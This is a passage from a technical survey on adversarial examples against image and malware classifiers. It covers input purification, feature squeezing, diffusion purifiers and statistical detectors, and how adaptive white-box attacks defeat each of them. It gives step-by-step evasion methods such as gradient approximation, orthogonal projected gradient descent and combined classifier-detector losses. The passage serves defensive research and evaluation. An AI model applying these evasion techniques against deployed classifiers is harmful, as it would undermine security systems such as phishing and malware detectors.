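With three bits, 2ᵇ − 1 is 7, and only eight levels remain, about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale.

| Original value | Multiplied by 7/255 | Rounded | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3.02 | 3 | 109 |
| 118 | 3.24 | 3 | 109 |
| 120 | 3.29 | 3 | 109 |
| 128 | 3.51 | 4 | 146 |

Rounding removes a change from 110 to 118, but it enlarges a change from 120 to 128 to about 36 because those values lie on opposite sides of the rounding boundary at 127.5. If the values in a picture are spread evenly over the range, a change of 8 carries about 22% of them across a boundary. Each of these changes becomes about four and a half times as large and the rest disappear, so the average change is still 8.

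Rounding can even help an attacker who knows where the boundaries are. Lowering the cat picture's score by 0.96 normally requires changing every value by 8/255, an L2 distance of 1.74. After 3-bit rounding, the attacker can lower the score by the same amount by moving only the 22% of values that are close to a boundary just across it, an L2 distance of about 0.5. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, warns that a badly built cleaning step may enlarge the perturbation.

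Rounding pixel values works best on images that are already nearly black and white. If a defender reduces MNIST digits to one bit per pixel, a change of up to 0.3 can't alter the rounded value of any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, as most pixels do. On adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, one-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

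Smoothing uses neighbouring pixels. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value in a small window around it, so a single white dot on a grey surface vanishes. This makes it effective against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, which rounding leaves almost untouched. Non-local means averages similar patches from a wider area of the picture. Xu and colleagues tried these steps on CIFAR-10 with eleven attacks that took no account of the cleaning:

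| Cleaning step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 2.27% |
| Reduction to 5 bits | 94.55% | 20.55% |
| Reduction to 4 bits | 93.11% | 44.82% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 53.00% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 89.29% | 77.27% |

The steps that undo more attacks also destroy more of the detail the classifier needs. At these rates, the median filter prevents more mistakes than it causes only when more than about 7% of inputs are adversarial, even if no attacker learns about the filter. For reduction to 5 bits, the threshold is under 2%.

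JPEG compression also discards detail, mostly fine patterns that people hardly notice. Its effect on perturbations can be modest. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 16 levels, in which compression at a quality of 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of the successful adversarial examples.

### Feature squeezing as a detector

Xu and colleagues proposed comparing the classifier's answers before and after cleaning, a method they call feature squeezing, rather than using any of these steps as a defence on its own. The two answers should be similar for a legitimate picture, but may differ greatly for an adversarial example if cleaning restores the original answer. An attacker could exploit one-bit rounding used alone, for example, by setting every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see a plain grey image, but the rounding would turn it into any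 black and white picture the attacker chose.

The detector measures the difference as

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

where g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes, and the score adds up the differences regardless of sign. It ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.93 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.02 for "horse", and after smoothing gives 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The score is 0.78 + 0.75 + 0.03, or 1.56. The CIFAR-10 detector had a threshold of 1.14, so it would reject this image. A legitimate cat whose probabilities moved from 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 would score 0.14 and pass, and the system would return the answer for the original picture. Unlike direct cleaning, the detector doesn't reduce the quality of the pictures on which the final answers depend.

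Since a defender rarely knows which attack to expect, the detector uses several squeezers and takes the highest score. For CIFAR-10 these were reduction to 5 bits, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means, so the classifier runs four times on each picture. The defender needs only legitimate pictures to set the threshold, which Xu and colleagues chose so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. The detector caught 98.15% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet. The false positive rates, or shares of legitimate inputs wrongly flagged, were 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33%. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every successful example from some of Carlini and Wagner's attacks but only about 21% from the fast gradient sign method. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, overall detection fell to 61.88%.

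An attacker can defeat the comparison by finding a picture that the classifier gets wrong both before and after squeezing. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this by attacking two copies of the network at once, one of which received a smoothed picture. They left rounding out of the gradient calculation, restarted the attack from different random points, and checked which results still worked after rounding. Against a detector that combined 3-bit rounding with a 2 × 2 median filter on CIFAR-10, they succeeded on every image they tried. The average L2 distance was 0.601, compared with 0.214 for an undefended network, but they describe the changes as still very small. The adversarial examples had an average detector score of 0.168, which is less suspicious than the 0.225 average for unaltered pictures.

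He et al. also attacked each step separately. The median filter didn't increase the distance (0.205), while 3-bit rounding raised it to 0.945. A detector that includes this rounding should be about as hard to fool as the rounding alone, so the larger distance is probably due more to an inefficient search than to a strong defence.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker can evade feature squeezing without knowing it is in use. They raised κ, the margin by which Carlini and Wagner's attack makes the wrong class lead. A wrong answer with a large lead is more likely to survive squeezing, and the detector misses the attack if the classifier gives the same answer before and after. For untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, success against the detector rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 96% at 50 and 100% at 70. The average L2 distance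 grew from 0.27 to 2.83, but they reported that the images still looked much like the originals.

Xu and colleagues replied to He and colleagues with a test on MNIST, using their own network and a much lower threshold. The adaptive attack's success rate fell to 68%, and to 1% when they limited the change to any pixel to 0.3. The 1% may overstate how well the detector works, because they appear to have clipped perturbations that the attack had computed without a limit, and an attack designed for the limit could do better. Varying the rounding threshold at random cut the 68% to 17%, but an attacker who allowed for three possible thresholds raised it to 46.5%. They had no adaptive results for their full detectors on colour photographs.

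### Obfuscated gradients

Many cleaning steps looked strong in their first tests because of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call it obfuscated gradients when the defence's design causes it, and distinguish three forms. Rounding and other steps without useful slopes produce shattered gradients. Random steps produce stochastic gradients, which differ each time the attacker computes them. Long chains of calculation can produce gradients that shrink towards zero or become extremely large.

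An attacker can get past shattered gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, its simplest version is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

An attacker can get around a cleaning step by cleaning the image, computing the classifier's gradients for the cleaned version, and using them to alter the original as if cleaning had changed nothing. This works because cleaning must leave an image roughly unchanged for the classifier to recognise it.

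With 3-bit rounding, the earlier pixel value of 120 becomes 109. If the loss rises as the rounded value rises, an attacker using steps of 2 moves the original value to 122, 124 and then 126, all of which still round to 109. The fourth step reaches 128, which rounds to 146. The true slope was zero at every point along the way, but the attacker could still use the borrowed slope to choose the direction. For a cleaning step that is smoother but more complicated than rounding, the attacker can substitute a similar function.

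If a defence transforms inputs at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. One defence scaled each ImageNet picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. An attacker doesn't have to try them all, because the average over a sample gives a good enough direction. The defence's designers had thought that an attack over so many combinations was computationally impossible.

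Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six completely and one partially, within the limits that the designers themselves had set. For the four that change the picture or its encoding and for which they give the earlier figure, the results were:

| Defence | Method | Earlier accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
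|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | rounding, JPEG, cropping, or rebuilding from clean patches | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing | random size and position | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the picture towards a more probable one, using a generative model | 46% | 9% |

Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network and to 5% for a detector based on internal activations. Defense-GAN, which rebuilds MNIST digits with a generative model, kept 55%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one kept 47% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 and the other kept 15% at 0.015. The new attacks did not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had reported.

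Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of misleading gradients: black-box attacks beat white-box ones, single-step attacks beat iterative ones, random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, and success rates don't rise when larger perturbations are allowed or don't reach 100% when perturbation size is unlimited. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that a defence that shows none of these signs may still owe its score to misleading gradients.

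### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images, and can generate a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used this ability in a defence called DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the incoming picture x′:

x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z

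Here z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures steadily more alike. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know which attack to expect.

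Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much hides the object. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tried settings from 30 to 300 noising steps. By the formula, 30 steps leave the picture at 99% of its strength, with noise of standard deviation 0.11, and 300 steps leave it at 63%, with noise of 0.78. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) gives results for DiffPure on ImageNet at three noise levels. From the lowest level to the middle one, robust accuracy rose from 40.63% to 48.24% and clean accuracy fell from 73.96% to 72.85%. At the highest level, robust accuracy fell to 41.67% and clean accuracy to 61.71%.

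Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against adaptive attacks. The obvious attack computes gradients through the whole denoising process, but this requires storing intermediate results from every step. They instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient with little memory by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver. Under AutoAttack with these gradients, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, several points better than the best adversarially trained networks in their comparison.

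Lee and Kim replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, and computed gradients directly through it. Using projected gradient descent with gradients averaged over random draws, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used the adjoint method. Accuracy fell further for GDMP, a similar diffusion method, from 75.59% to 24.06%, and for DISCO, which uses a different kind of generative model, from 47.18% to zero. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, left DiffPure at 63.60% even with the better gradients, so testing with it alone would have missed much of the weakness.

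Later studies largely confirmed the lower figure. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient and used more attack steps and random samples, which put DiffPure at 45.83%. To save memory, an attacker can store only some of the intermediate results and recompute the rest. *DiffAttack* (2023) saves memory by processing the chain in segments. *FlowPure* (2025) says the robustness of diffusion purification is frequently overestimated, and calls a newer attack, DiffHammer, the strongest at the time. *AMRM-Pure* (July 2026) still warned that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of these defences.

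The DiffBreak attack of 2025 makes smooth, broad changes to a picture and limits them by how similar the two images look, instead of by a maximum change per pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports that it reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This figure isn't comparable with the 46%, because the two limits allow different changes. *TARO*'s own purifier held up much better under the same attack, but only its designers' tests support this so far.

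DiffPure probably does less to remove perturbations than its name implies. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who also knows the random numbers they will use. The purifiers then showed little ability to remove perturbations, so most of their robustness came from randomness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they seldom restore the original input and more often weaken or redirect the perturbation. It also explains why attacks that treat the purifier as if it changed nothing work well against JPEG and smoothing but much less well against diffusion, which considerably alters even clean pictures.

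Published scores can therefore overstate how well a purifier works. In Lee and Kim's test, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% when the attacker used the approximation and 46.84% when the attacker used direct gradients. The frequency-domain study also used the approximation to test its own purifier on CIFAR-10, so the true figure could be far lower than the 89.07% it reports. DiffPure's 46.84% is close to what the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues achieved in 2017, and well below the 75.28% of the best current adversarially trained network.

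### Reasons to keep these steps

The results above mostly concern attackers who have white-box access and know about the cleaning. Someone who downloads an attack program, runs it on a public model and submits the output is in a weaker position. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that simple cleaning partly protected AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages, as long as the attacker didn't know about it. With JPEG compression, robust accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know and 8.3% when they did. With added random noise, it was 39.6% and 12.1%. The samples were small, with margins of error of up to about 12 points either way for the higher figures, but the gaps are too large to be chance.

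A defender can't count on that ignorance. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the network's design and how its owners trained it, and can query it. Some unskilled attackers also don't use small perturbations. Those who targeted the commercial phishing detector sent cropped and blurred images, and rounding pixel values will do little to counter these.

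Cleaning can also increase the computation an attack needs. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a diffusion purifier that reduced accuracy from 70.7% to an average of 19.9%, which took two high-end graphics processors two days. Athalye and colleagues object that a defence is no more robust just because attacks on it take ten seconds instead of one. They are right about robustness, and 96 processor-hours won't stop a determined attacker, who can rent them. Needing that much computation may still discourage someone who would gain little from each success. However, purification also adds computation for the defender, who must run a large network many times on every legitimate picture.

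Validation is fully useful regardless of how well the other steps work, because a classifier will receive truncated files, wrong units and missing fields even if nobody attacks it. Decoding each upload and saving it again in a standard format also removes malformed data that might exploit a bug in later software.

Tests can overstate how much cleaning inputs helps an adversarially trained network. Xu and colleagues tested one such network on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, above the 0.3 used in training. One-bit rounding of the inputs raised accuracy from 14.84% to 94.21%, but the attack did not account for the rounding. When Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend and an adversarially trained network together, the combination was no more robust than the network alone. Lee and Kim found a case where cleaning reduced robustness. A robust classifier kept 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack,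 and adding a purifier called SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76%. Under an attack that used direct gradients, the combination kept only 49.28%, less than the classifier alone. Defenders therefore have to attack the cleaning step and the model together, with gradients that pass through both, before counting the step as an improvement.

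## Detecting perturbed inputs one at a time

A defender can refuse to classify a suspicious input instead of cleaning it. A detector computes a score for each input, and if the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the input or sends it to a person. Feature squeezing computes this score by comparing the classifier's outputs for the input before and after cleaning. Most other detectors measure how much an input differs from normal data.

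### The assumption that perturbed inputs look unusual

Anomaly detection assumes that perturbed inputs lie away from normal data. Ordinary camera noise almost never moves a picture in the direction an attacker chooses, so a perturbed picture might have unusual pixel statistics or produce unusual activations (the numbers a network's inner layers compute). The defender measures the normal range of these values on legitimate inputs and rejects any input too far outside it.

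Standard attacks often do produce inputs that are unusual in this sense. But such an attack selects its result only for fooling the classifier, and a vast number of other inputs within the budget would fool it too. The detector's score is one more function of the same pixel values, so an attacker with white-box access can compute its gradient and search for an input that passes both models. The most common method is to minimise a weighted sum:

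L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

Here L measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong answer the attacker wants, g is the detector's score, and λ sets their relative weight.

The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows how much this can increase the perturbation an attacker needs. Its 3,072 weights are all +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can lower the cat picture's score by the necessary 0.5 by changing every value by about 4.2 brightness levels. Suppose the detector's score is also a weighted sum with weights of ±0.01, and the picture starts just below the detector's threshold. For 2,304 of the values, the change that lowers the cat score raises the detector's score. For the other 768, it lowers both. The original attack raises the detector's score by 0.25, so the system rejects the picture. An attacker who knows the detector's weights can instead change all 768 values that lower both scores and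 only 768 of the others, so that the effects on the detector cancel. The attack still works, but because it changes half as many values, it has to change each one twice as much, by about 8.3 levels.

### What the detectors compute

The most direct approach is to train a classifier to distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones. The defender attacks their own network, labels the results "adversarial" and trains on them and clean images. Each input's score is the predicted probability of the "adversarial" label. Some versions add an eleventh class to a ten-class classifier, while others train a separate network on the images or on the classifier's activations. Such a detector may learn features specific to the attacks in its training set.

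Statistical tests compare inputs with a reference set of clean ones. A well-known measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 · average κ(x, y)

The function κ gives the similarity of two inputs, x and x′ come from the reference set, and y and y′ come from the inputs under test. If both sets follow the same distribution, inputs are as similar across the sets as within them, and the measure is close to zero. To decide whether a value is too large, the defender pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and recomputes the measure for each split. The defender raises an alarm if the original value exceeds, say, 95% of the recomputed ones. This test needs a batch of inputs and doesn't show which of them are perturbed. Other tests work on a single input, for example by adding random noise to it many times and measuring the average change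 in the predicted class's lead over the other classes.

Another family measures density or distance in activation space, where each input is a point whose coordinates are its activations. Kernel density estimation asks how many training images of the predicted class lie nearby:

density(x) = average over training images s of exp(−‖z(x) − z(s)‖² / σ²)

Here z(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. An input with a low density counts as suspicious.

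The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the average for a class, allowing for how much each activation normally varies and how the activations vary together. A simpler diagonal form treats the activations as independent and adds up ((zᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)², where zᵢ is the input's value for activation i, μᵢ is the class average and σᵢ is the standard deviation. A difference of 1.5 from the average adds 9 to the sum if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 if it is 3.

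Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius around a point brings in four times as many neighbours, the points locally fill two dimensions, and if it brings in eight times as many, they fill three. With distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours, the usual estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

The detector built on this measure assumes that adversarial examples have higher values than clean images, because a perturbation moves them off the thin surface on which normal data lie. It is the activation-based detector on which Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 5%.

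MagNet, a defence from 2017, uses reconstruction error. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on clean images only, so it should rebuild normal images well and unusual ones badly. The score is ‖x − A(x)‖, the distance between an image x and its reconstruction A(x). However, the autoencoder is itself a neural network, so an attacker can include its error in the weighted sum.

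Uncertainty can also serve as a score. The simplest versions use the classifier's highest probability, or its energy, −ln Σ exp(Zᵢ), which takes all the class scores Zᵢ into account. A more elaborate version uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The detector runs the network L times with different random choices and computes

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

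where F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs give 1 and 0 for two classes and the other half give 0 and 1, U is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The hope is that perturbed images will produce less consistent answers than clean ones.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their undefended networks were 99.4% accurate on MNIST and 91.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. They used their own attack, which searches for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that causes a misclassification, and considered three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker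 knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has to train a substitute and rely on attacks against it also working on the real one.

Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed. A network that took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input had detected 99% of examples from simpler attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. MMD failed to distinguish 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones.

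One detector worked because of a peculiarity of MNIST. It used principal component analysis, which rewrites each picture as a combination of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. Adversarial digits had more weight on the least variable patterns than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST but slightly above zero after an attack. On CIFAR-10 they found no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images.

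For the perfect-knowledge attack, they combined classifier and detector into one function with an extra class:

G(x)ᵢ = Zᵢ(x) for each real class, and G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x)

D(x) is positive when the detector would reject the input. If the highest class score is 10, the extra class scores 12 and ranks first when D is 0.2, but scores only 8 when D is −0.2. The attacker can then treat G as an ordinary classifier and aim for one of the real classes. This defeated the detectors based on a second network. Against the kernel density detector, the attack instead added a penalty whenever the density fell below the median for training images.

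| Detector | Test set | Caught when the attacker didn't know of it | Average L2 change, undefended | Average L2 change, detector evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on images | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | effective, no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
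| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Evading kernel density detection required the largest change to MNIST images, enough for people to begin to notice it. The method was useless on CIFAR-10, because 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the original photographs.

Dropout uncertainty resisted attack best of the ten detectors, and was the only one Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. It still caught 60% of the examples they made with the extra-class function. They attributed this to the function being hard to optimise rather than to the strength of the detector, because the uncertainty is computed from probabilities whose gradients vary enormously in size. They then fixed the random choices in dropout to obtain several ordinary networks and looked for one perturbation that fooled them all, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10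 the perturbation measured 1.1, about five times as large as without the detector but still imperceptible. An example that fools many random versions of a network has to be almost as general as one that transfers to a separately trained network, and transfer normally takes a larger change.

That generality also helps an attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters. On MNIST, the examples that evaded dropout-based detection on one network fooled a second network, trained on different data, 90% of the time. The rate rose to 98% when the average change to the image increased from 3.68 to 4.23.

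### Better attacks on better-tested detectors

By 2020 most designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and circumvented every one with attacks that were consistently simpler than the designers' own. The designers had often reused an attack devised for another defence, or combined so many objectives that the attack couldn't satisfy them together.

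One of the defences Tramèr and colleagues attacked was the noise test described above, whose designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They noticed that standard attacks either stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer, or go so far past it that the classifier's confidence is abnormally high. To avoid both signs, they chose a clean picture from another class and perturbed the original until its class scores matched that picture's. A detector that examines only those scores then has little evidence of an attack. The noise test caught 17% of these examples, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When the attack also averaged over random noise, the test caught none, and the classifier got every example wrong.

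A second detector rejected an image if noise changed the classifier's output too much, or if an attack needed too many steps to change it. The second condition was meant to exclude examples far past the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues first computed a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

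A third defence held up better. It used one adversarially trained detector for each class and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. At a 5% false positive rate, a better attack reduced its robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. When the detectors also classified the images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than standard adversarial training achieves. Tramèr and colleagues thought much lower figures were unlikely, because extra attack steps and restarts reduced accuracy by only about one more point.

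With a weighted sum, an attack may use most of its budget lowering a detector score that is already low enough to evade detection, while the classifier still gives the right answer. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes two attacks designed to avoid this. The selective attack works only on whichever goal it hasn't yet met, fooling the classifier or evading the detector. The orthogonal attack also removes the part of each step that would affect the other model's score. If a step of (1, 1) in two pixel values would help to fool the classifier, but raising the first value would raise the detector's score, the attack takes the step (0, 1).

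Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had previously broken. The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the classifier during training, so that attacks are drawn to them and produce recognisable activations. Dense layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with another that works on a transformed image, and the steganalysis detector examines differences between neighbouring pixels. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a randomly chosen wrong class and passed the detector at a false positive rate of 5%.

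| Detector | Earlier attack success | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% |

The steganalysis result is for a reimplementation that used simpler features and a neural network instead of the original ensemble. The designers of the honeypot and dense-layer detectors confirmed that the new examples evaded their systems.

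### Detectors proposed in 2026

Five years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes defence research as a cycle in which adaptive attacks break one proposal after another. Some new detectors have not been tested against adaptive attacks at all. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, March 2026) proposes a detector for robots' cameras and acknowledges that adaptive attacks can bypass many detectors, but its experiments use only the fast gradient sign method. Its validation accuracies are mostly 0.7 or 1.0, and once 0.3. A test on three images would give these values, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector works even against that simple attack.

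*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) returns to testing batches of inputs. MMD failed in 2017 when applied to raw images, but newer versions apply it to the classifier's activations and do much better. They still need many inputs. In one test, MMD detected 91% of batches of 100 adversarial examples, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. MMD mainly registers a shift in the average, so *USAD* also measures how widely the activations spread and how they respond to random noise. With only ten queries and a budget of 4/255, the new test detected almost every adversarial batch. Zhou and colleagues report that it also withstood an adaptive attack. The test only establishes that a batch differs from the reference set, so a harmless change in the data can also trigger it.

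The most informative adaptive test comes from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, published in November. They leave the classifier alone and train a copy of it as a verifier. During training, an attack looks for images that make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer and also make the verifier miss the right one. The verifier then learns to give these images their correct labels. When the system is in use, the score is

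A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose)

If the classifier outputs "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images score above it.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their verifier and four older kinds of detector, targeting each detector's own score. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes), with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows what share of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector.

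| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Highest probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Simple classifier on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

The verifier's advantage comes from its training against adaptive attacks. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing that training raised the share of attacks let through from 53.8% to 99.8%. Another part of the method, which makes the training examples imitate the activations of their target class, slightly weakened detection. Removing it lowered the share of CIFAR-10 attacks let through from 57.2% to 51.1%, but also lowered the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

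The verifier is thus an adversarially trained network in a different role, and it stops about as many attacks as one might expect from such a network. A small adversarially trained classifier keeps about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, against untargeted attacks, which are easier for the attacker. This similarity is consistent with a theorem that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. A separate verifier has the advantage that the original classifier still labels the images, with about 93% accuracy on clean ones, compared with 85.7% for the verifier. However, the system rejects 5.55% of clean images and has to run two networks.

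Protection was much weaker under an attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, which got through 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. Image size may explain much of the difference. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74 for a 32 by 32 image, as in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and about 5.2 for a 96 by 96 image, as in STL-10. A limit of 3.0 is therefore well above the 8/255 equivalent for the smaller images but below it for STL-10.

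*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) had already trained a detector against attacks on both the classifier and the detector, treating the training as a contest in which the attacker adjusts the image and the defender adjusts the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, addresses a different problem, how to move a detector from one network to another without rebuilding it. Its final evaluation also uses attacks aimed at the classifier and detector together.

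### What it costs to evade two models

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful even if an attacker can evade it, because fooling both the classifier and the detector may take a larger change or more work. In the 2017 tests, the change needed was no larger for a method that blurs each picture before classifying it, but five times as large for dropout on CIFAR-10. For feature squeezing, the earlier attack by He and colleagues needed a change nearly three times the usual size. Needing a larger change matters most when the attacker's budget is small. Dense layer analysis stopped 17% of the attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues at a budget of 0.01 and none at 0.031.

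The extra computing an attacker needs is usually modest. Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet. Against the detector that counts attack steps, Tramèr and colleagues found that a simple search took several minutes per image because every check ran another attack, so they replaced it with a faster search. The defender also has to run such checks on every legitimate input. The noise test with ten sources runs the network thousands of times for each image.

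The need for human expertise may be a greater obstacle to attackers, at least until AI models can supply it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that someone has to design each adaptive attack by hand.

Malware attackers face restrictions that image attackers don't. Malicious programs change over time, so a classifier trained on last year's files gradually becomes less accurate. Some defenders therefore add a drift detector, which flags files unlike the training data for an analyst to inspect. An attacker has to get past this detector too, even though it isn't designed to catch attacks. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested attacks against a classifier and drift detector together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026).

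The experiments tested two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses an autoencoder trained to keep harmless and malicious files apart in its compressed representation. It measures a file's distance from the centre of each class, compares this with the median distance of the training files, and uses the lowest resulting anomaly score. Transcendent instead calculates the proportion of a class's training files that are at least as atypical as the new one. If the proportions are 0.40 for the predicted class, "harmless", and 0.05 for "malicious", the file's score is 0.40 × (1 − 0.05), or 0.38. The files with the lowest scores go to the analyst. In most experiments the analyst could inspect 500 files from a month's 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps.

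The attacker knew only 10% of the training files and built substitute models from them. They computed a single perturbation to add to every malicious file. The perturbation could only increase features, for instance by making a file larger, because removing things might stop the file from working. In the Windows data, only 17 of 2,381 features could change. These limits did little to protect the classifier on its own. With changes of up to a quarter of each feature's range, 77.7% of malicious files passed as harmless, and with changes of up to three quarters, all did.

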